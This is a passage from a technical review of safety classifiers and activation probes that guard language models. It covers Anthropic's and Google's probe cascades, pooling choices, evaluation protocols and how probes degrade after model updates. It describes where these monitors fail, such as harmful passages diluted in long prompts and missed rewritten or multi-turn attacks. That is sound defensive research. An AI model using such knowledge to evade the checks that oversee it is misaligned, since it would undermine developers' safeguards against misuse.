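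In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) studied how a probe draws its boundary, using nine language models and seven benchmarks and leaving out one benchmark at a time. A fitted probe uses logistic regression to find the best boundary for the training data. A class-mean probe measures how far a prompt lies along the line from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The Geometry-Lite method combines both measurements with a comparison to similar stored prompts. It summarises in 39 numbers how far a prompt lies on the safe or unsafe side in each layer.

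| Probe | AUC, familiar benchmarks | AUC, benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted, best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| Fitted, all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| Class-mean, all layers | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

The class-mean probe lost only 0.022, and the two-dataset example suggests why. A class-mean direction weights format and harm equally in that example because the class averages differ by 2 on both. The fitted head gives format four times as much weight as harm because format varies less. The class-mean head would classify 96.3% of familiar prompts correctly, slightly fewer than the fitted head, but it would flag 50% of the harmful emails, compared with 9% for the fitted head.

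This stability doesn't make class-mean probes much better on new data. With all layers in use, class-mean and fitted probes both reached an AUC of 0.889. Sim and Park also measured how far apart safe and unsafe prompts lie, in units of their spread. For the fitted boundaries, this separation fell from 2.80 in training to 0.85 on the three hardest benchmarks. For the class-mean directions, it fell from 1.06 to 0.95. The final separations are similar, and the main difference is that the fitted probe's training figure greatly overstates its separation on the benchmarks.

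David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, also found that class-mean directions transfer. They left out one source of attacks at a time and compared its prompts with a shared pool of harmless ones. The AUC was 0.93 for a Llama model, 0.96 for Qwen and 0.74 for Gemma. Appending a short instruction, such as one to classify the prompt, raised Gemma's AUC to about 0.93. Because the harmless pool was apparently the same throughout, a direction that only pointed away from familiar harmless prompts could also score well. David and Fomin say they don't claim their probe detects harmfulness as such.

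### Whether the two sides measure the same thing

The results of the two studies mostly don't conflict, because the studies used different training data and measures. Wang and colleagues counted the verdicts of classifier heads trained on two datasets. Sim and Park trained probes on six benchmarks at a time and measured AUC, which depends only on how a probe ranks prompts. If every safe prompt scores 0.7 and every unsafe one 0.9, the AUC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every prompt, including the safe ones.

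XSTest pairs safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. Wang and colleagues' heads flagged 40% to 80% of its safe prompts. When Sim and Park left XSTest out of training, even their best single-layer probe ranked its unsafe prompts above its safe ones 97.5% of the time. Their result is the best evidence that probes can detect more than alarming words. Schwarz found much weaker results on requests matched in surface form, so how well probes do this probably depends on how closely the prompts match.

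The findings would make sense if the activations contain a harm-related signal that carries over to new datasets, but a head trained on a few one-sided datasets mixes that signal with clues about source and phrasing. Even then, a probe that ranks prompts well may not work as a filter. David and Fomin's fitted Llama probe, without any added instruction, had an AUC of 0.83 on Mosscap but caught only 5% of it at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 78% of AdvBench at the same rate.

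### A minimum test protocol

The evidence supports at least these tests for any prompt classifier trained on combined datasets:

1. Remove duplicates and count the distinct requests. In Fomin's benchmark, 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found a published set of attacks that all shared one underlying request, and rebuilt it with 850 different ones.
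2. Publish the share of harmful prompts in each dataset, and calculate how well a rule that knows only the source would do. A classifier that barely beats this rule in an ordinary test has shown very little.
3. Leave out whole datasets, both harmful and harmless, and leave out closely related ones together. Report recall and the false positive rate for each dataset, because an average can hide a source on which the classifier fails completely.
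4. Run a word-count classifier on the same left-out datasets. If it does as well as the probe, the test can't show that the probe has learned anything deeper.
5. Test matched prompts in all four versions, harmful and harmless, each in the original phrasing and in a paraphrase. Leaving out datasets doesn't expose a shortcut that all of them share, such as alarming words. For injections, add a scrambled control. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a probe with that AUC in the ordinary comparison scored 0.489, no better than chance, at telling real injections from scrambled ones.
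6. Set the threshold on harmless prompts that appear nowhere else in the test, and report recall at a fixed, low false positive rate. The best threshold for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, so a threshold chosen on the test data makes the results look better than they would be in use.

Each round of leave-one-dataset-out testing takes only minutes with logistic regression on stored activations. The protocol tests the classifier on unfamiliar prompts, but not on prompts that people have adapted to get past it, which a developer has to test separately.

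## Probes on a language model's own activations at Google and Anthropic

The activation probes in the previous section ran on open models in research benchmarks. Google and Anthropic have built probes to guard their commercial models, and both have published the probes' error rates and costs.

An activation probe needs no separate encoder because the guarded model already does the equivalent work. To write a reply, the model turns each token into a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. The probe takes these vectors, called activations, as input and adds little more than a weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

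The probe can also use information that the guarded model has computed about the text. A small encoder may fail to represent a request in a rare language or a cipher that the larger model can interpret. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes defended against enciphered requests better than language models did.

### From many tokens to one score

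A text encoder usually produces one embedding for a whole text, but a language model produces a vector for every token. The developer therefore has to choose how to combine these vectors, a step called pooling. The simplest method is to average them, which works badly when the harmful part of a prompt is short.

Suppose a prompt has 50,000 tokens and 50 of them are harmful. If h₀ is the typical state at a harmless token and h₁ at a harmful one, then

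mean = (49,950 h₀ + 50 h₁) / 50,000 = h₀ + 0.001 (h₁ − h₀)

The harmful tokens move the average by 0.1% of the difference between the two states. Unrelated detail in a picture similarly weakened Stable Diffusion's filter.

Now suppose a linear probe gives harmless tokens a score of −4 and harmful ones 6, and flags a prompt whose pooled score is above zero:

| Prompt | Mean | Maximum | Highest mean of ten tokens in a row |
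|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 50 harmful in a row | 1.00 | 6 | 6 |
| 50,000 tokens, 50 harmful in a row | −3.99 | 6 | 6 |
| 50,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores 10 by accident | −4.00 | 10 | −2.6 |

The maximum finds the harmful passage in a prompt of any length, but a single odd token can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above zero, independently of the others, the maximum wrongly flags 0.01% of prompts with 100 tokens, 4.9% of those with 50,000 and 59% of those with 900,000. A rolling mean ignores isolated odd tokens, but a cluster of them can still cause a false alarm. The mean also dilutes harmful passages shorter than its window.

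### Anthropic's comparison with dedicated classifiers

Anthropic's earlier defence, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two separate language models, one to check prompts and one to check replies. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this defence cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

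Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for classifiers that need less compute. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons, and compared the probes with dedicated classifiers of four sizes. They measured performance with a form of AUC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lower rates.

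A linear probe that averaged the activations did worse than the smallest classifier, which cost 0.6% as much to run as the guarded model. The team then kept the same kind of probe but scored each token separately, and took the highest value of a moving average:

mₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 mₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of token t. The last four tokens carry 94% of the weight, so this is close to a maximum. With this change, the probe did slightly better than a classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the guarded model.

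Retraining a copy of the model's final layer worked better still. It performed about as well as a classifier a quarter of the model's size, and retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear further gain. Fully trained classifiers that did equally well on new attacks had a much lower loss than the retrained layer on data like its training data, so a developer who used that data to choose between them would have rejected the retrained layer.

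The compute figures are only partly measured. Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential, so the team used illustrative values of 0.1% of the model's compute for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer. The test also included no attacks aimed at the probes, so it doesn't show how well the probes would withstand such attacks. The team made about 4,000 of the harmful prompts by disguising a fixed set of dangerous questions in various ways, and another 2,500 came from people trying to beat other classifiers on other models.

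### Constitutional Classifiers++ in production

The later system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, puts a linear probe in front of a larger classifier. The probe uses activations from all layers and scores every token as the conversation proceeds, but each training label covers a whole conversation. If a harmful conversation begins harmlessly, ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the beginning a low score.

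Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position by how harmful it looks to the probe:

weight of position t = exp(s̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(s̄ₖ)

If the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −2 and 4, the third gets 99.7% of the weight, so the harmless beginning hardly counts. In a harmless conversation, the same rule concentrates the penalty on the most suspicious passage.

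The team tested a version of the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the defences, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, so the probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The paper gives no figure for these false positives, although scientists are the users most likely to notice them.

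In production, the probe never refuses anything alone. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25, so a confident classifier can overrule the probe.

For one month from 1 December 2025, the team ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. If nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The share of real misuse that the system catches is unknown.

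The paper compares four designs:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

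The clearest result is that the probe cut the cascade's compute to about an eighth. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The company's announcement reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. The fall is smaller when measured against the team's own rebuilt version of that system, which refused 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the one with it.

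The evidence on robustness is also weaker than it looks in the table. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The newer cascade received fewer attempts, so even if the two cascades were equally robust, it would show at most one such vulnerability about half the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the team changed some of the questions and the rewards between tests.

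Participants in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest system, and none found an attack that worked for all eight questions. This is limited reassurance, because the programme had also produced no such attack on the cascade without a probe, and expert attackers outside the programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its output, but the published evidence is indirect. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than another classifier's did. This explains why combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps, but it doesn't measure how hard the probe is to fool.

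Anthropic has since added another layer that reuses the model's computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes appending a short instruction after each reply, which the model answers with a brief safety assessment. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both miss. But the paper also reports that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

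### Gemini and the step from short to long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes that use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. Harmless cybersecurity requests can look much like harmful ones, because defenders ask about the same techniques as attackers.

The team trained on short prompts and some conversations with several turns. The test data differed from the training data in several ways:

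- Ordinary requests came from a different Google product and were all about coding.
- Some harmless prompts and conversations dealt with security and resembled attacks.
- Some attacks became clear only over several turns.
- Long prompts surrounded a request with whole collections of computer code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.
- Some attacks used known jailbreaks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten others to hide their purpose.

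Averaging failed completely on long prompts. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

An attention probe tries to avoid dilution by learning which tokens deserve more weight. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, giving a vector yⱼ. With learned vectors q and v, its score is

Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

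The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines how harmful the token looks. The published probes use several pairs of these vectors and add the results.

Learned weights help in short prompts, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one. Then 50 harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight in a prompt of 100 tokens, but 0.8% in a prompt of 900,000.

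The team's MultiMax design drops the weights and takes the maximum:

maxⱼ (v · yⱼ)

Its other design, the rolling attention probe, applies the attention formula to every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result:

maxₜ [ Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) ], with j running from t − 9 to t

Harmless tokens elsewhere in the prompt no longer affect the score of a harmful stretch, and a single odd token has to compete with its neighbours. These are the main results, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, for comparison:

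| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 8.20% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear, moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 75.41% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.28% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
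| MultiMax | 7.76% | 0.4% | 3.28% | 30.50% | 5.17% | 44.78% |
| Rolling attention | 1.23% | 3.03% | 11.48% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.06% | 19.67% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The moving average that fixed Anthropic's probe in 2025 also finds nearly all the long attacks here, but it flags three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The drawback of using a maximum is clearest with an attention probe that the team trained normally and switched to the maximum only in use. That probe caught all the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts.

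The rolling attention probe is the best compromise among these designs, and the team selected it for further experiments. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also works. It missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The team also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. AlphaEvolve independently produced pooling similar to MultiMax, and its best probe performed about as well as the rolling one.

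Some of these rates are imprecise because the samples appear to be small. The percentages for long attacks are all consistent with a sample of 231 prompts. If that is the sample size, the rolling probe missed seven, and its true miss rate could be from about 1% to 6%. The percentages for harmless security conversations are consistent with a sample of only 61.

Better pooling helped much less with the other shifts. The rolling probe still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, perhaps because the training data included only 41 of them. It also missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

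### Combining errors and combining classifiers

To rank the classifiers, the team combined nine error rates into one weighted average. The published formula gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on security questions 2. But the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weights, the rolling probe's weighted error would be 4.2% rather than 2.64%, and Flash's would be 3.1% rather than 2.04%. The two linear probes would swap ranks, with the moving-average probe at 8.5% and the mean probe at 12.3%.

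Flash has the lowest error with either set of weights, although the paper states that one version of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models. Rolling probes do have lower error than the language models in an appendix that gives missed attacks even less weight. The choice between a probe and a language model thus depends on how many missed attacks a company would accept to avoid one false alarm.

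The probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than Flash, so the team tried a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Flash decides the cases in between. Anthropic's cascade sends every high-scoring case to the larger classifier, whereas this one relies on the probe alone for both very low and very high scores.

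The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. In the lowest-error setting, Flash handled 8% of prompts according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. At 8%, the cascade would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt, assuming prompts of typical length, so the one-fiftieth figure probably refers to a different setting.

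Google has deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment. They don't report the deployed design, its thresholds or its error rates on real traffic, so their test results don't show how well the deployed system performs.

### When averaging works

Averaging is sometimes a reasonable choice. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six other datasets.

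Mean pooling did almost as well as attention here, and both were more consistent than the maximum. According to the team, this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a maximum depends on the conversation's most alarming word or passage. Before choosing how to pool, a developer therefore has to decide whether a single passage is enough to make a text harmful.

The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, similar to medium-sized language models. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, about 4% of the probe's flags would be correct. The test may also have been easier than real use, because GPT-4o labelled the data and the team discarded cases that the model rated as ambiguous.

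Single words could still mislead the attention probe. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and the classification changed when the team removed the word "emergency". This is causal evidence that the probe used the word as a shortcut, though the team tried only about 100 hand-written prompts of this kind. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the intended setting to the training data improved performance.

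Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tried to improve the classifier itself. Their polynomial probe starts with a linear score and adds terms for combinations of activations:

s = b + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (z · uₖᵣ)ᵏ

Here z is the average activation, k runs from 2 to 5, and λₖᵣ and uₖᵣ are learned. The squared terms let the probe respond to pairs of features. The probe adds terms one degree at a time and stops as soon as the result is clear. Stopping early gave about the same accuracy as calculating every term, with little more computation than the linear probe.

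On the test part of WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the polynomial probe scored only 0.04 to 1.35 F1 points higher than the linear one across four language models. Both scored about 10 or more points lower than on held-out training data, so the choice of probe mattered much less than the change of dataset. The polynomial probe's extra terms also can't undo dilution, because they use the same average.

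Oldfield and colleagues present the probe as easier to interpret than a neural network, since an auditor can calculate exactly how much each pair of activations adds to the squared part of the score. In their example, a request for weapon instructions scored 18.11, and the strongest pairs added about 0.005 each. But a list of thousands of such contributions from unnamed pairs does little to explain the probe's decision.

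### What outsiders can check

Google and Anthropic release neither the weights of their production probes nor the activations, so outsiders need permission to edit an activation, look up the training examples behind a verdict or retrain a probe on better data. By contrast, anyone can download NVIDIA's random forest and its encoder, or read the vectors in Stable Diffusion's filter.

Researchers can test the methods on open models. McKenzie and colleagues published their data and code, and Oldfield and colleagues published their code. Kramár and colleagues repeated part of their work with an open Gemma model and public datasets. In that test, the ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the rolling one, with a median AUC of 0.983 against 0.979. The public datasets don't include the shift from short to long prompts, so the test can't confirm the main result.

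Outsiders can test the production systems only by sending prompts and observing the responses. They can't detect an escalation that ends in an ordinary answer. They can see a refusal, but it may come from the probe, the larger classifier or the model's own training. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions causes Fable 5 to hand over to the older Opus 4.8. Reports like this show that false alarms are a problem, but not which component causes them or how common they are.

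Measuring such rare errors takes many prompts. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, an auditor who sent 20,000 harmless prompts would expect ten refusals. The auditor would need about 47,000 prompts from each of two groups of users to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's refusal rate is twice the other's. Anthropic could make the same comparison from its own records, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues publish no refusal rates by language, profession or topic.

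The UK and US government institutes for AI security and standards and the research group FAR.AI attacked various versions of Anthropic's system, but the paper doesn't report their results separately. It does report that bugs in the software around the classifiers can create effective jailbreaks, so an auditor who received the probe's weights would still have to test the complete system.

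## What happens to the classifier when the encoder changes

A head's measured error rates hold only for the encoder version it was trained on, and developers who rent an encoder don't decide how long that version stays available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that on 2 June 2026 the company gave users of its older image models six months' notice. A 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* gave 2 February 2025 as the earliest possible retirement date for text-embedding-3-large, the encoder behind LionGuard 2. Activation probes have the same problem whenever a company updates the model they monitor.

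### Why a head fits only one encoder

Take again the head with w = (2, 1, 3) and b = −1.5, and the message with the embedding (0.8, −0.3, 0.5), which scored 1.3. Suppose a new version of the encoder is identical except that it outputs the second and third numbers in the opposite order. All distances between texts stay the same, so a new head would work as well as the old one did. But the old head now computes

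s = 2(0.8) + 1(0.5) + 3(−0.3) − 1.5 = −0.3

and the message passes at a threshold of 0.5.

Nothing makes separately trained encoders use the same coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and produce 4,096 numbers at each. The transferred probes did no better than chance.

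The software will report an error if the new embedding has a different length from the one the classifier head was trained on, but not if the lengths match. For example, OpenAI's older encoder text-embedding-ada-002 produces 1,536 numbers, and according to Vercel, developers can choose the length with the newer text-embedding-3 family. Someone who requested 1,536 numbers from a newer encoder could run the old head on them without an error, but the scores would probably be worthless.

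The classifier is more likely to keep working if the new encoder was fine-tuned from the old one, because fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights and may leave most of the embedding coordinates unchanged.

### A simulated update

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, by Sahoo and colleagues, reports an alarming result on embedding drift. The team took 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and embedded them with two Qwen language models, rescaling each embedding to length 1. They trained a logistic regression on 7,000 comments and tested it on 2,000. They then altered the test embeddings to imitate an encoder update, without retraining the regression.

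AUC started at 0.85 to 0.90. It fell by less than 5% when the drift σ was below 0.01, but was close to 0.50 when σ exceeded 0.02. According to the abstract, a σ of 0.02 rotates the embeddings by about 1 degree. If that were right, almost any update could disable a safety classifier.

The appendix gives formulas for three types of drift, and the same σ means something different in each. The angles below follow from those formulas for an embedding of 896 numbers:

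| Type of drift | New embedding, before rescaling to length 1 | Angle at σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | z + ε, where every coordinate of ε has standard deviation σ | 31° |
| Fixed shift | z + σv, with the same unit vector v for every text | 1.1° |
| Rotation | cos(θ) z + sin(θ) Qz, where Q is a random rotation and θ = σπ/2 | 1.8° |

Noise of 0.02 looks small, but over 896 coordinates it adds up to a vector of length 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60, more than half as long as the embedding itself. Noise that large could well damage a classifier, but the damage should grow gradually. If scores are roughly normal with the same spread in both classes, and the class averages lie d spreads apart, then

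AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Noise that is r times as large as the spread lowers this to

AUC = Φ(d / √(2(1 + r²)))

Suppose AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.80 at σ = 0.01, about the largest drop the paper allows. Then r is 0.72 at that noise level. Because r is proportional to σ, AUC should be about 0.72 at σ = 0.02 and 0.68 at σ = 0.028, where the team measured 0.4975. The paper's own estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio also implies milder damage. The estimate is 2.79 at σ = 0.02, so noise would reverse the verdict on only about 5% of texts with a typical score.

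A fixed shift should hardly affect AUC at all, because it changes every score by the same amount:

w · (z + σv) + b = s + σ(w · v)

Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 changes the effect of such a shift only slightly. The shift can put all texts on the same side of the threshold, which would reduce accuracy to 50% on a balanced test set. But it leaves the order of their scores, and therefore AUC, almost unchanged. Yet the paper reports that all three types of drift reduced AUC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at their largest.

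The headline claim is therefore not credible as it stands. The 1-degree figure fits only the fixed shift, which shouldn't lower AUC, while the noise that could lower AUC rotates the embeddings by 31 degrees. An error in processing the altered embeddings might explain why such different changes gave the same result, though we can't confirm that from the formulas. The team also didn't test any real updates, and they caution in their appendix that real updates may cause a different kind of drift.

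### Confident errors

The paper's point about confidence is sounder. Mean confidence, the average probability that the head gave to its own verdicts, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while accuracy fell to 51.7%. According to the paper, 72% of the errors came with a confidence above 0.8, and the team calls these silent failures. But the paper also reports that 38.4% of all test comments got confident wrong verdicts, which would be about 80% of the errors.

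The classifier head can make confident errors after an encoder update because its confidence depends only on how far a score is from zero. A score of 3 means 95% confidence that a comment is toxic, and a score of −3 means 95% confidence that it is harmless. If an update changes which comments get which scores without moving the scores closer to zero, the head's confidence stays as high as before.

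Still, an operator who rescored the same 2,000 comments would have noticed a sign of the failure in this experiment. Mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73, more than ten times the drop that chance could plausibly produce. In live traffic, a change in what people write could hide or imitate such a fall.

The team also concludes that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic and harmless comments harder to separate. However, their base model has 0.6 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned model 4 billion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares models of equal size and reports the opposite. In all four model families, a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model had an AUC 0.016 to 0.052 higher than one trained on its base model.

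### What real updates do

Tsatsos mainly tested whether an old probe still works on a new model. He trained probes on four base models with XSTest and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

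Geometry explains part of this. If the direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps cos(θ) of the separation d. At 30 degrees it keeps 87%, which lowers an AUC of 0.93 only to 0.90. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, somewhat more than expected from the angles.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found more damage in 2,520 tests on two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, was nearly harmless, with AUC falling by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. Probes for personal information degraded most, with large drops in 57% of all their tests, compared with 8% for probes trained on XSTest.

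The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement. Duan tested six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos used the layers that worked best on the training prompts. The two also used different kinds of fine-tuning, and only Duan tested probes for personal information.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Even when AUC holds, the old threshold may no longer fit. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. They ran 18 such tests, covering 16 updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed within those limits in seven. AUC never moved by more than 0.0058. These are five of the tests:

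| Update | AUC before | AUC after | Harmful prompts caught before | Harmful prompts caught after | Change in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 0.917 | 0.911 | 39.6% | 79.1% | × 17.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 0.920 | 0.921 | 41.3% | 68.1% | × 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 0.916 | 0.916 | 42.0% | 57.0% | × 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 | 0.973 | 73.8% | 36.5% | × 0.055 |
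| OLMo-2-7B, last step of training | 0.986 | 0.986 | 83.1% | 83.5% | × 1.06 |

In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's 17.4 differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it is an average of ratios over many random splits of the prompts.) A modest shift in scores is enough to cause this rise. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising every harmless score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 above the new average, so 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. If the scores of harmful prompts shift by the same amount, AUC doesn't change.

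The fourth row is more dangerous because the filter had lost half its recall, but an operator who looked only at false alarms would see an improvement.

The largest increases came when a chat model replaced a base model, possibly in part because the chat models received prompts without their usual chat formatting. The four later training steps that Shire and Kim tested changed the false positive rate by less than a quarter, so small updates may often be harmless. The models had at most nine billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test of the probes in Gemini or Claude.

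### Repairing the head

If only the threshold is wrong, the operator can rescore stored harmless prompts with the new model and pick the threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in nine of their tests, and the false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recall may not recover, however. For the probe in the first row of the table, it was 35.1% after the threshold was reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

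If the coordinates have changed, the operator can learn a map from the new embeddings to the old ones. This takes a collection of texts embedded by both encoders, but no labels. The simplest method finds the matrix A that minimises

Σᵢ ‖A zᵢ(new) − zᵢ(old)‖²

and then runs the old head on A z(new). For a linear head this only changes the weights, since w · (Az) = (Aᵀw) · z. The old encoder must still be running when the operator collects the pairs, unless they stored its embeddings, so the work has to start before the provider shuts it down.

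Companies already use such maps outside safety. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a system where moving to new embeddings can take months or even quarters because the models that use them need retraining. A linear map back to the previous version matched the old results in tests on live traffic. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) compared maps between successive versions of a film recommender and found that one restricted to rotations and reflections did better than an unrestricted linear map.

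Maps restore a safety probe's ranking of inputs better than its threshold. Duan's map repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although the standard was lenient and counted recovering half the lost AUC or getting back above 0.70 as a repair. The probes for harmful requests and personal information returned almost exactly to their original AUC. Shire and Kim measured the false positive rate after mapping. It was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with an unrestricted linear map, and in 13 of 27 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. Operators therefore have to reset the threshold after fitting a map.

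Bakker and Louizos describe each text by its angles to several hundred fixed example texts, called anchors, instead of by its coordinates, and train the head on those angles. Rotating the embedding space leaves the angles unchanged, so the head can move to another model once that model has processed the anchors. In two tests of detecting unsafe replies, moving a head to a different model lowered its average AUC from 0.949 to 0.864 and from 0.875 to 0.836. With three newer models from other families, results ranged from 0.575 to 0.876, too uneven to rely on without testing.

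Retraining is often simpler when the builder has kept the labelled texts. A head like LionGuard 2's trains in about a minute, but the builder first has to embed all the training texts again. In Duan's experiments, retrained probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC.

### A check to run at every update

An operator can find out which repair is necessary with a fixed set of labelled texts that played no part in training the head:

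1. Store the texts themselves, with their labels and the head's current scores. Stored embeddings alone are useless after an update, because only the old encoder could have produced them.
2. Before switching, embed every text with the new encoder and score it with the unchanged head and threshold.
3. Compare the false positive rate and recall with their old values, both overall and for each group or type of harm that matters, and compare AUC.
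4. If AUC has held but the error rates have moved, set a new threshold. If AUC has fallen, fit a map or retrain the head, and then set a new threshold.
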